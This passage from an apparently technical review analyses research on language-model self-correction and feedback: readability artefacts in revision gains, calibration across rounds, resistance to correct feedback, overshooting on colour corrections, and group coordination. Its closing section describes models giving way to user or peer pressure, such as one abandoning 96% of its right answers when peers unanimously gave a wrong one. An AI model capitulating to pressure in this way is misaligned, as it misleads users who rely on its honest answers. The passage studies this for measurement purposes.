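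The first part covers questions where both answers were readable. It equals the share that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. The second part is the share that went from unreadable to right, and the third is the share that went from right to unreadable. Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| First answer | Revised answer | Questions | Effect on the number right |
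|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 57 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | +3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 22 | 0 |
| Unreadable | Right | 10 | +10 |
| Unreadable | Wrong or unreadable | 5 | 0 |
| Right | Unreadable | 1 | −1 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but only 1 of the 10 percentage points comes from changed answers. The repair rate of 33% (13 of the 40 answers that the grader first marked wrong) is also misleading, because the model corrected only 3 of the 25 wrong answers that were readable both times (12%).

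Chen and colleagues applied this split to 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma 4 12B. The table shows some of the results in percentage points, except for the last column, which gives the share of answers that changed among those readable both times.

| Model and questions | Total change | From changed answers | From readability | Answers changed |
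|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, ARC | −4.0 | −4.7 | +0.7 | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, TriviaQA | +0.8 | +0.7 | 0.0 | 19.2% |

The largest gains came almost entirely from unreadable first answers that became readable after revision. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, readability had a larger effect than changed answers, by a median of 5.5 points. The 2-billion-parameter model appeared to gain 8 points on MMLU, but the answers it actually changed lowered its accuracy.

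In these results, models did not consistently change written answers more often than chosen ones. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models changed at most 3% of their chosen answers and about 2% of their numerical ones, but 11% to 19% of their short answers to trivia questions. Some of the changed trivia answers may be new wordings of the same answer. The smallest model changed 17% to 20% of its chosen answers but only 4.5% of its numerical ones.

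### Reading the same replies again

The measured effect of revision could depend on the prompt and the space allowed for the reply. In an early version of the experiment, revised replies often ran out of space before reaching an answer, and some models copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in. Revision seemed to lower the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K by 6.8 points, but 6.5 of those points came from replies whose answers could not be read. With clearer prompts and more space, the same model gained 1 point after revision.

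Readability did not explain every such difference. The 2-billion-parameter model lost 21.3 points on GSM8K with the early prompts, 9 of them because its answers actually changed. With the new prompts, it lost only 2.3 points to changed answers.

When an unreadable answer becomes a right one, the split also doesn't show whether the model had the right answer all along or corrected a mistake. To find out, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both replies and added a short ending, such as "Final answer (a single letter):". They then allowed the model to produce only an option letter or, for GSM8K, a number, so every answer was readable.

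For the 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the apparent gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. The estimate from changed answers alone was 0.7 points, so the new reading closed 9.2 points of the 13.8-point gap, or 67%. Among combinations where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, the median share closed was 71%. The paper counts eight such combinations, but its table contains six, which give that median.

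For the two larger Qwen models, about 5 points of the MMLU gains therefore remain unexplained. Revision may have corrected some mistakes in the unreadable replies. The added ending may also have had its own effect, since it prompts the model for an answer again.

Chen and colleagues then tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in five combinations of model and task. Revision appeared to raise accuracy by 8 to 27.5 points, but changed answers added a net zero points in all five. In two of the combinations, between 2% and 3% of the readable answers changed, with as many corrections as new mistakes.

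These five results are weaker evidence than the main 29. Between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, so the split gives little information about a large share of the questions. The researchers did not repeat the constrained reading for these models, and they lost access to Hy3 before finishing.

The main tests have limits as well. Chen and colleagues had already seen early results when they introduced their rule for excluding combinations with too many unreadable answers. They also switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning. The answers that are readable both times are not a random sample, because revision affects which answers are readable. The questions on which a model runs out of space might be the ones it has trouble with.

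Other published results may not carry over to new models for a similar reason. Chen and colleagues tried an earlier study's prompt, which tells a model to keep its answer if it is confident and update it otherwise. That study reported that GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 74.9% to 78.5% after a further step settled disagreements between the two answers. With the same procedure, Qwen3.5 9B's score fell from 89.5% to 88.2%. The procedure marks the final answer with a symbol that Qwen also uses for headings, which made some answers unreadable.

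Rahmani and colleagues' results may contain the same error, though this doesn't show that they do. Some of the changes they counted from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, could be answers that only became readable or unreadable. The gain of 4 points for chosen answers on TruthfulQA is small enough for this to matter. Applying the split to their saved replies would show how much of the difference between the formats comes from changed answers.

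### Confidence over repeated rounds

Revision can change a model's confidence even when its answer stays the same. In an early study, *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) found that repeated revision improved calibration. They gave Zephyr 7B, an open model, multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes and asked it in each round not to rely on bias. The model was underconfident at first, but its confidence rose over the rounds, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell and settled by the first or second round.

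They also had the model rewrite text to make it less toxic, and measured its rank-calibration error, which is how far a model departs from the rule that less certain answers should be worse on average. This error levelled off around the sixth round. An updated version of the study, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern.

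In that version, performance on multiple-choice tasks typically settled after one round, while performance on written tasks took more rounds to settle. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater complexity of free text. But the tasks also differed in subject, and some involved images.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reached the opposite conclusion about calibration. They had Llama 2 7B and a small DeepSeek reasoning model answer MMLU questions, comment on their answers and revise them over several rounds. Both models became more overconfident, and fewer of their high-confidence answers were right in the fifth round than in the first. Llama 2's accuracy also fell when it revised without step-by-step reasoning.

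The two results are compatible because ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, which can shrink or grow as confidence rises. If a model's confidence rises from 70% to 90% over several rounds while its accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. If its accuracy rises only to 62%, the gap grows to 28. Liu, Mao and colleagues told the model in every round to avoid bias and scored its answers for bias, whereas a general request to improve an answer to an exam question gives no such direction.

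The evidence for a steady rise in ECE is also weaker than the summary of *Beyond Accuracy* suggests. The DeepSeek model's ECE was high from the start and stayed high. Llama 2's was lower, but the researchers report only that it did not exceed 0.7. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.7 only if at most 30% of its answers are right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Results in this range are weak evidence about models that answer most exam questions correctly.

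Huang, Li and colleagues also tried to correct the models' confidence with a form of temperature scaling. They recommend in their abstract correcting it after every round, but in their experiments a single correction after the last round gave a much lower ECE. A correction before revision lost its effect, perhaps because each later round changed the model's confidence again.

Later studies mostly examine longer interactions instead of intrinsic revision. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, and cites a survey that links growing context to inflated confidence. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions rose from 6% to 26% between its first and second answers, after the user tried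 to persuade it to change its answer. This rise therefore does not show the effect of revision alone.

### Moral and other judgement answers

Very little evidence shows whether revision brings a model's judgements closer to people's. Most studies of "moral self-correction" use questions with a correct answer. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, tested Mistral 7B on questions that mention two social groups but do not give enough information to choose between them. The subject is moral, but the model chooses from listed answers, and the correct one is always "unknown".

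Asking the model to avoid stereotypes raised its accuracy after five rounds from 79% to 92% on questions about gender identity and from 59% to 87% on questions about age. With step-by-step reasoning, it reached 99% on both. But a model could follow the instruction by choosing "unknown" more often, without getting better at weighing a moral question.

The same study covered a task closer to a judgement question, in which the model had to continue a text without being toxic. Revision lowered the average toxicity score from 0.053 to 0.043. The researchers then showed the model two of its own replies from different rounds and asked which was less toxic. It chose correctly less often than revision had lowered toxicity. They conclude that a model can improve a reply without recognising that it is better.

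That comparison is not quite fair, because two replies from neighbouring rounds may be almost equally toxic and so hard to rank. The result still fits the idea that the instruction improves the text directly, without the model first finding a fault in it. A toxicity score also doesn't show where people disagree about the text.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models that sometimes act against their own moral judgement when a scenario gives them an incentive to do so. Asking them to think about what was at stake before choosing moved their choices back toward that judgement. In both models that showed this gap between judgement and choice, it helped more than an unrelated task of the same length.

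The target in this experiment was the model's own judgement, so the result does not show that the choices moved closer to what people would choose. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens also changed its decision in 4 of 16 scenarios, though not always in the same direction. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) again concerns first answers, comparing those of five frontier models with and without extended reasoning.

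For ratings, the closest evidence comes from asking a model to rate the same text several times. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small open models rate 300 replies three times each and compared the ratings with those of nine people. Both models largely repeated their own ratings, but even the better model's ratings correlated at only 0.34 with the human ratings. A model that keeps its rating after reconsidering it may therefore be repeating an error.

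Ratings can also change by chance. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated each reply ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and at least one in five ratings differed from the most common score. If a model gives a reply the same score 80% of the time, two independent ratings of that reply will differ about a third of the time. To show that reconsidering improves ratings, an experiment would have to compare revised ratings with ratings made from scratch, and measure both against the ratings of many people.

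## Whether correct feedback moves answers toward a target

Correct feedback can help a model more when it rules out more possible answers, but only if the model uses it.

### How much each kind of feedback rules out

The least informative feedback is the single word "wrong". Suppose a question has $K$ equally likely answers, one of which is right. Rejecting one answer leaves $K-1$, and the information gained, in bits, is

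$$I = -\log_2\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

This is 0.42 bits for a four-option question and 0.0014 bits for an AIME problem, whose answer can be any of 1,000 integers.

A guesser that never repeats a rejected answer needs at most three rejections to find the correct option on a four-option question. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so after ten rejections the same guesser, choosing blindly, has a 1 in 990 chance of being right on its next guess. In free text the number of wrong answers is unlimited, so learning that one answer is wrong gives almost no information about what to write instead.

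Telling a model that its answer is wrong helps if the model already has a good second candidate. If it gives 50% to a wrong answer, 40% to the right one and 10% to all others combined, it should give the right one 80% after the wrong answer is rejected.

When the possible answers have an order, feedback can also give a direction. "Too low" or "too high" lets a reviser halve the remaining range with each guess, and adding the distance identifies the answer. For an integer from 0 to 999, a reviser told only that a guess is wrong may need up to 1,000 guesses. With the direction, it can reach the answer in at most 10, and with the distance as well, in at most 2.

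| Feedback | Example | Most corrections an ideal reviser needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "That is wrong" | 999 |
| Direction | "Too low" | 9 |
| Direction and distance | "Too low by 25" | 1 |

The value of feedback about where an error lies depends on what the reviser can do with it, so such feedback doesn't fit on this scale. A model told that its third step is wrong still has to work out the right step. Even when Tyen and colleagues showed PaLM 2 its first wrong step, most of its wrong answers stayed wrong.

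*Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) arranges hints for repairing computer programs in six levels. The first describes only a symptom, such as an output larger than expected. The second adds the kind of input that causes it, such as duplicate values, and the third names the information the program fails to track. The fourth points to the faulty part of the code, the fifth gives the missing condition or idea, and the sixth describes how to implement the repair.

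They control the level of feedback because results are otherwise hard to interpret. A model may succeed only because a hint gave away the solution, or fail because the hint was too vague to act on.

### Ten attempts with an informed teacher

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested how much models improve with nearly ideal feedback. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the solver receives feedback and tries again, up to ten times, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in the prompt. The loop stops at the first right answer, so the damage rate is zero.

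The researchers compared three types of feedback. In the first, the solver was told only that its answer was wrong. In the second, the solver wrote an analysis of its mistake after seeing the correct answer and, if available, a worked solution. In the third, a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the analysis from the same information. A filter removed the correct answer from the feedback but left the explanation.

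In one of their examples, a man starts with 58 golf balls and loses 23, then 2 more. The solver correctly computes 58 − 23 = 35 but then subtracts 2 from 58. The feedback is to subtract the 2 from 35, which gives the solver the location of the error and most of the fix.

The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included AIME problems, trivia, MMLU, and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options). Two others were multiplying five-digit numbers in base 10 and in base 16.

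Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then more slowly. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points below their target accuracy on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. No model got above 20% accuracy on base-16 multiplication.

The target is the accuracy of an ideal solver that uses all the feedback it receives. It can be below 100% because some of the feedback was bad. The researchers had another model, o4-mini, read the attempts on questions that were still unsolved and decide why each had failed. If 10% of questions remained unsolved and bad feedback explained 30% of those failures, the target would be 97%.

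For the two Claude models, o4-mini labeled 63% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the task, as failures to follow the feedback. Two people checked a sample of these labels and agreed with 96% of them.

A target set this way may still be too high because correct feedback is not always sufficient. A solver can accept a hint about an AIME problem, try to apply it and fail because the next step is too hard. The AIME set also has only 30 problems, so a shortfall of 15 to 25 points is only about five to eight problems.

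The curves show early gains and then almost no improvement, which implies that some questions had a high repair rate and others a rate close to zero, even with an informed teacher. If the repair rate had been a constant 50% per round for all questions, only about one in a thousand of the initially wrong answers would remain after ten rounds.

### Sticking to rejected options

Multiple-choice questions offer a stricter test, because a solver can reach the right answer by elimination without understanding the feedback. With four options, elimination takes only three rounds, and the models had ten. They often returned to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong, although Jiang and colleagues had expected that they might use elimination.

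Llama 4 Maverick's results on GPQA show how much this lowered accuracy. The model reached 96.5% with detailed feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, but 85.9% when told only "wrong". With four options and ten attempts, a model that never repeated a rejected option would have reached 100%. Maverick left about 14% of questions unsolved when told only "wrong", whereas random guessing, with repeats allowed, would leave about 6% unsolved.

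On AIME, where elimination is useless, Maverick got 73.3% with detailed feedback and about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. The other two Llama models also gained far more from detailed feedback on AIME than on GPQA. This fits the argument that "wrong" gives less information about an open question, but scores on AIME also had more room to improve. With detailed feedback, Maverick solved about half of the AIME questions that it could not solve with "wrong" alone, and about three quarters of those on GPQA.

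A model that keeps its answer after feedback isn't always wrong. In one published example, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It chose wheat, and chose wheat again after being told to look for an earlier crop. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to wheat breeding in Mexico in the 1940s, so the answer key may be wrong. A measure of resistance to feedback counts such cases against the model.

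### Why models repeat rejected answers

Jiang and colleagues ruled out several possible causes of this resistance. Models did not resist more on trivia about well-known people and things, with fame measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. They also did not resist noticeably more on problems that needed more steps. The models did not all fail on the same questions either. Of the GPQA questions that at least one Llama model failed to solve, all three failed on only 7%, compared with 36% on AIME.

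Jiang and colleagues reported different findings about confidence in two versions of their paper. In the first, from June 2025, they measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in the first answer to each multiplication problem and found no significant link with later improvement. In the published version, they used semantic entropy, the spread of a model's sampled answers after grouping them by meaning, and found that confident answers were more resistant to correction.

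The two results can both hold because token probabilities and agreement between samples measure confidence differently. If the second result is right, overconfidence makes a wrong answer look reliable and also makes it harder to correct. The models' own statements did not reveal this difficulty. In more than 95% of cases, the output stated that the model understood the feedback and was willing to change its answer.

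The text of the failed attempt may itself contribute. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that act by writing commands to software tools. Once the prompt contained a failed command and its error message, all six models became more likely to write exactly the same command again. The log-probability of the repeated command rose by 17.38 on average, a factor of about 35 million in probability. Such large factors are possible because any particular string is extremely improbable until it appears in the prompt. The models' most probable output was an exact copy of the failed command in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

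Most of the increase remained when a neutral result replaced the error message. The models could sometimes read the message, but their tendency to copy had a stronger effect. Jiang and colleagues also kept every rejected answer in the prompt, so copying could explain some of the persistence they observed. However, their models were much larger and were not writing commands.

One remedy is to stop the model from repeating rejected answers. Jiang and colleagues had two Llama models write 25 answers in each round, removed any already rejected, and picked one of the rest at random. They also raised the sampling temperature each round to vary the answers more. The higher temperature alone hardly helped, because the new answers were mostly wrong. Adding the filter raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open tasks, but it still fell short of the target. The elimination argument predicts this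 shortfall on open questions, because a filter removes only a few of the many wrong answers.

### Newer models and training on feedback

The closest study to a replication on newer models is *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. The researchers paired GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models with a teacher that had access to the solution or the results of hidden tests. The tasks were advanced mathematics, abstract visual puzzles, competitive programming and a set of hard reasoning problems. A check flagged the teacher for giving away the solution in only 0.3% of cases.

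All four models left many problems unsolved after several rounds of feedback. Larger Gemini models tended to do better, and GPT-5 gained more than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the mathematics problems, though both started at almost the same accuracy. Some of each gain may come from the extra attempts, since a problem counted as solved once any attempt was right. The models all date from 2025, so the study shows that models released after Claude 3.7 still had difficulty using correct feedback, but not that the frontier models of late 2026 do.

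In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong formula for the behaviour of an equation far from the origin. When the teacher pointed to the faulty assumption, the model considered the hint, found no error in its reasoning and repeated the formula. The teacher then named the exact term that failed to cancel, and the model gave the same formula a third time without reasoning.

Training can reduce this behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher, rewarding it whenever it reached the right answer, whether on the first attempt or a later one. They then tested it with a teacher on linguistic puzzles, visual puzzles and programming problems, none of which it had trained on. Its average score rose from 31.9 to 38.9, while ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts left it at 31.9. Two thirds of the gain came from the linguistic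 puzzles, where the score rose from 42 to 56. Scores on the other two tasks rose by 3 to 4 points each.

Resistance to feedback therefore comes partly from training and is not a fixed limit. A model that has learned to change its answer when a teacher objects may also change it when the objection is wrong. Klissarov and colleagues leave that question open.

More informative feedback also doesn't always produce better answers. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of planning puzzles, gave models feedback at several levels of detail. With one style of prompt, a reasoning version of GPT-5 solved more puzzles as the feedback became more informative, up to 68%, but it solved fewer with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini did best when the researchers saved their progress and asked them to continue, without any feedback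 on the content. For them, the extra attempts seem to have mattered more than the content of the feedback.

### User feedback on written responses

To separate the effect of feedback from the effect of a second attempt, an experiment must also have the model revise without feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) included this comparison in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 500 difficult requests, such as software and mathematics questions, with responses from OpenAI's o3 model, and had another model insert an error into each response in four different ways. One way was to leave out a crucial detail, so that, for example, a command to delete inactive users from a database became a command to delete all users.

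The simulated users gave feedback at three levels of detail, saying only that the response was wrong, naming the problem, or explaining how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each response with and without feedback. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the problem.

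| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Gain as a share of problems left without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 26% | 53% | 36% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models benefit far more from feedback holds in percentage points, but Qwen3-8B also had many more problems left to fix. The last column, calculated from the other two, accounts for this difference. By that measure, the larger model made better use of feedback, especially feedback from real users.

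The high rates without feedback are consistent with the weak results on self-correction, because the models were revising o3's responses rather than their own, and each response contained a planted error that they might notice.

The figures for real feedback are less certain. People's agreement with the judge's verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 on the inserted errors but only 0.24 on real feedback, where a user may write "that's not right" without saying what would count as a fix.

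This study mostly excludes judgement questions. The researchers kept only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which removed about half of the real cases. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference rather than pointing out an error. The researchers also left creative writing out of the main results, because people judged that the inserted changes had spoiled the response in only 59% of the samples, compared with 92% for the difficult requests.

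A preference test can hide the benefit of feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro directly compared Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions of each response, one made with feedback and one without. In the cases with inserted errors, it chose the revision without feedback 38% of the time and the one with feedback 27% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Many of these choices may be reasonable, because often both revisions had fixed the error. But when only the revision with feedback had fixed it, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that revision just 55% of the time, compared with 81% for Qwen3-8B's revisions.

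In the real conversations, the corresponding figures were 34% and 54%. Some of those apparent mistakes may come from the unreliable verdicts about what had been fixed. The result for inserted errors is more reliable, and it means a developer who measures feedback by a judge's overall preference can conclude that useful feedback is worthless.

### Direction without distance

When the answer is a colour, researchers can measure how far each revision moves as well as whether it moves the right way. In *ColorRef* (2026), Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues had Qwen3-14B guess which colour an internet user had called, for example, "dark lavender shoot" or "dreamy kiss". A program with access to the recorded colour then issued up to three directions at a time, such as "Make it darker and more green", and the model guessed again.

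"Dreamy kiss" has no single correct colour, so the model's first guess is a matter of judgement, and the target is one person's answer. Corrections can move the model toward that answer even if other people would prefer the first guess.

The researchers measured distance in CIELAB, a colour system in which distances roughly match how different two colours look. Over 1,000 descriptions, three rounds of correction reduced the mean distance from 42.33 to 22.15. Only 38 of the final guesses came within 5 units of the target, compared with 5 of the first guesses. Guesses for the abstract names improved most, from a mean distance of 51.64 to 23.51, but they had also started furthest away.

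The directions alone leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the target lies on a scale from 0 to 100 and the first guess is 50. Halving the remaining range after each correction brings the guess within 6.25 units of the target after three corrections. But halving requires the earlier corrections, and at each round Qwen3-14B received only the description, its latest guess and the latest feedback, which don't show how far the range has already narrowed.

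### When a step in the right direction increases error

A revision can follow the requested direction and still end up further from the target. Let $v$ be the change that is needed and $u$ the change that the model makes, both as vectors in colour space. The squared error changes by

$$\lVert v-u\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2 - 2\,v^\top u$$

If the step points in exactly the same direction as the change needed, it brings the answer closer to the target only when it is less than twice as long as that change. A longer step overshoots the target by more than the original error.

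Words such as "much" can make a model overshoot the target by more than its original error. Loyola and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B moved a colour toward red by a median of 1.1 units for "a little", 6.8 for "somewhat" and 76.3 for "much". If a colour needs to move 24 units toward red, any step shorter than 48 units reduces the error. "Much more red" moves it about 76 units, which leaves it about 52 past the target, while "somewhat more red" leaves it about 17 short.

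The model understood the words in the sense that it moved toward red, and moved further when the words were stronger. A test of either ability would not have revealed the problem.

As a remedy, the researchers fitted the wording to the model. They measured the model's typical response to each phrase on 32 colours. For new colours, a program chose the phrase whose typical response was closest to the change needed. They compared this with a fixed rule, which used "a little" for changes below 9 units, "somewhat" for changes up to 18 and "much" above that. The targets were 6, 12 or 24 units away from 128 starting colours, so the average distance before any correction was at most about 14.

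| Instruction | Mean error, Qwen3-14B | Mean error, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 11.91 | 8.36 |
| Phrase chosen by fixed rule | 12.36 | 11.06 |
| Phrase fitted to the model | 6.86 | 5.89 |

With the fixed rule, a correction in the right direction was hardly better than no correction for Qwen3-14B. Fitting the phrases nearly halved the error in both models, mainly by preventing large overshoots. Corrections that increased the error fell from 318 to 58 for Qwen3-14B and from 333 to 75 for Gemma.

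Most smaller changes were unaffected because the two methods, the fixed rule and fitted phrases, often gave the same phrase, so the median difference between them was zero. With Gemma, 1,398 colours were within 5 units of the target under one method and 1,400 under the other.

Numerical instructions, which gave the size of the change and told the model to leave the other two axes alone, brought the colours almost exactly to their targets. In a smaller test with up to five corrections per colour, Qwen3-14B reached 200 of 200 targets with numbers, 192 with fitted phrases and 148 with directions only. So the models could make precise changes but lacked a reliable link between ordinary words and the size of a change.

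These tests used two small models with reasoning switched off, and each correction concerned a single axis. Loyola and colleagues did not try fitted phrases in the guessing game, where several axes change at once. The same problem could arise when a person asks for a text to be "much shorter" or a score to be "somewhat lower", but the experiments cover only colour.

### Numerical feedback in groups

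Numerical feedback helped much less when several models had to share a correction. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, used a game in which each player picks a number and the group's numbers must add up to a hidden target. The players cannot communicate or see one another's numbers. After each round, they all learn whether the sum was too high or too low, and in some games also by how much. If the group has not succeeded after 15 rounds, the game ends and is scored as 15 rounds.

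The researchers compared groups of language models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study. The table gives the mean number of rounds for groups of two or three players, with the models reasoning step by step.

| Players | Told only too high or too low | Told the exact error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.3 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.1 | 9.0 |
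| Llama 3.3 | 7.2 | 10.3 |

The models were faster than people when the feedback gave only the direction. Feedback that gave the exact error more than halved the rounds people needed, but it helped the two DeepSeek models only a little and slowed the other two models down.

Numeric feedback is hard to use because it gives the group's error rather than each player's. If three players learn that their sum is 30 too low and each adds 30, the new sum is 60 too high. A group that corrected its error exactly would have a slope of −1 between the error and the next change in its sum. The average slope was −0.767 for people, who corrected too little, and −1.386 for language models, which corrected too much.

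The average slope doesn't explain the whole difference. A group that started 100 too high and always followed the models' average slope would be 39 too low after one round, then 15 too high, then 6 too low. It would overshoot every time but still come close within a few rounds. But actual groups of four to seven Llama 3.3 players nearly always ran to the 15-round limit.

The rest of the explanation is probably how often individual players changed their numbers. People changed theirs less as the group got closer, and in the largest groups about a fifth of them kept the same number for a whole game, which no language model ever did. When nearly everyone adjusts in every round, no player can predict what the others will do.

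This result doesn't conflict with the success of numerical instructions in *ColorRef*, where one model made the whole change and was told exactly which change to make. The group study also used older models, from 2024 and 2025.

### Ratings revised toward human scores

Testing whether feedback on some essays improves a model's ratings of others is more useful than testing whether the model corrects its ratings of the same essays. A model told that its rating of an essay is two points too high can reach the human score by subtracting two, which shows only that it can follow an instruction.

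In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025), Harada, Yoshida and colleagues tested this by having models revise the rubrics they used to score essays. A model scored ten essays and explained each score. The researchers then gave it the human scores, and it compared them with its own and wrote a new rubric. They kept the new rubric if it improved agreement with human scores on 100 other essays, and repeated the procedure ten times. Finally, they tested the best rubric on essays they hadn't used in any earlier step.

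They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. The table shows agreement on the test essays for three starting rubrics. ASAP is a set of school essays, and they used only the responses to one question, scored from 1 to 6. TOEFL11 contains essays by learners of English at three levels.

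| Starting rubric | ASAP, before | ASAP, after | TOEFL11, before | TOEFL11, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official rubric | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified version | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Score scale only | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

On ASAP, the gains carried over to new essays whatever the starting rubric, but on TOEFL11 only the simplest rubric improved. Revision helped four of the five models on ASAP and two of the five on TOEFL11. Agreement on TOEFL11 was higher from the start, so the models had fewer errors to learn from, which may be why they gained less.

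The new ASAP essays answered the same question as the essays used for revision. The revised rubrics contained rules of the form "if X is present, give score Y", which may be useless for a different question. Harada and colleagues did not test whether they are. Their method also needs 200 human-scored essays for each model and dataset.

A simpler correction works when a model's main fault is scoring too strictly or too generously. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Comparing a model's scores with human scores on 30 to 100 essays was enough to remove most of the error that such a correction can remove.

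A small sample is enough because the correction only has to estimate one number, the model's average error. Suppose a model scores essays 150 points too high on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 100. The standard error of the estimated average is about 18 points with 30 essays and 10 with 100. Subtracting the estimate from every score brings the scores closer to the human ones on average but does not change the order of the essays. To improve the order, the feedback has to change the criteria the model applies. A new rubric can do this, and examples of a student's earlier ratings did so in the study by Furuhashi and colleagues.

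In *LLM Judges as Raters*, averaging several ratings of the same essay by the same model made the scores more stable but no more accurate, because every rating shared the same bias. A correction for this bias can also go out of date. An upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, so a correction measured on the old version would have left new errors of up to that size.

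## Telling correction apart from giving way to pressure

A model that changes a wrong answer after feedback may have found its mistake or may just be doing what the user wants. If all the feedback is correct, both lead to the same answer.

### The right-versus-wrong test

A researcher can separate correction from giving way to pressure by pushing equally hard against right and wrong answers. The user objects to every first answer in the same words and names a different one, which is correct only if the first answer was wrong. The researcher then compares the repair rate (how often wrong answers become right) with the damage rate (how often right answers become wrong).

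Suppose three models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first always switches to the user's answer, the second never does, and the third switches on 70% of the questions it got wrong and 10% of those it got right. The table shows how many of each model's final answers are right.

| Model | User objects only to wrong answers | User objects only to right answers | User objects to every answer |
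|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Never changes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Discriminates | 88 | 54 | 82 |

When all feedback is correct, the model that always complies gets a perfect score and beats the one that discriminates.

Some real models come close to this extreme. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer questions and then read the answers of six simulated peers. Qwen2.5 7B corrected 98% of its wrong answers when all six peers were right, and abandoned 96% of its right answers when all six gave the same wrong answer.

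Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a mixed group of peers, unanimously wrong peers raised the average damage rate by 47 percentage points, while unanimously right peers raised the repair rate by only 19. But three of the six peers in the mixed group gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support in the baseline. The rates under unanimous pressure were much closer, at 63% for damage and 52% for repair.

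A model can also pass this test without examining the objection. Models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, so a model that gives way whenever it is unsure will correct more answers than it spoils. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare right and wrong answers in which the model had the same initial confidence.

### The FlipFlop experiment

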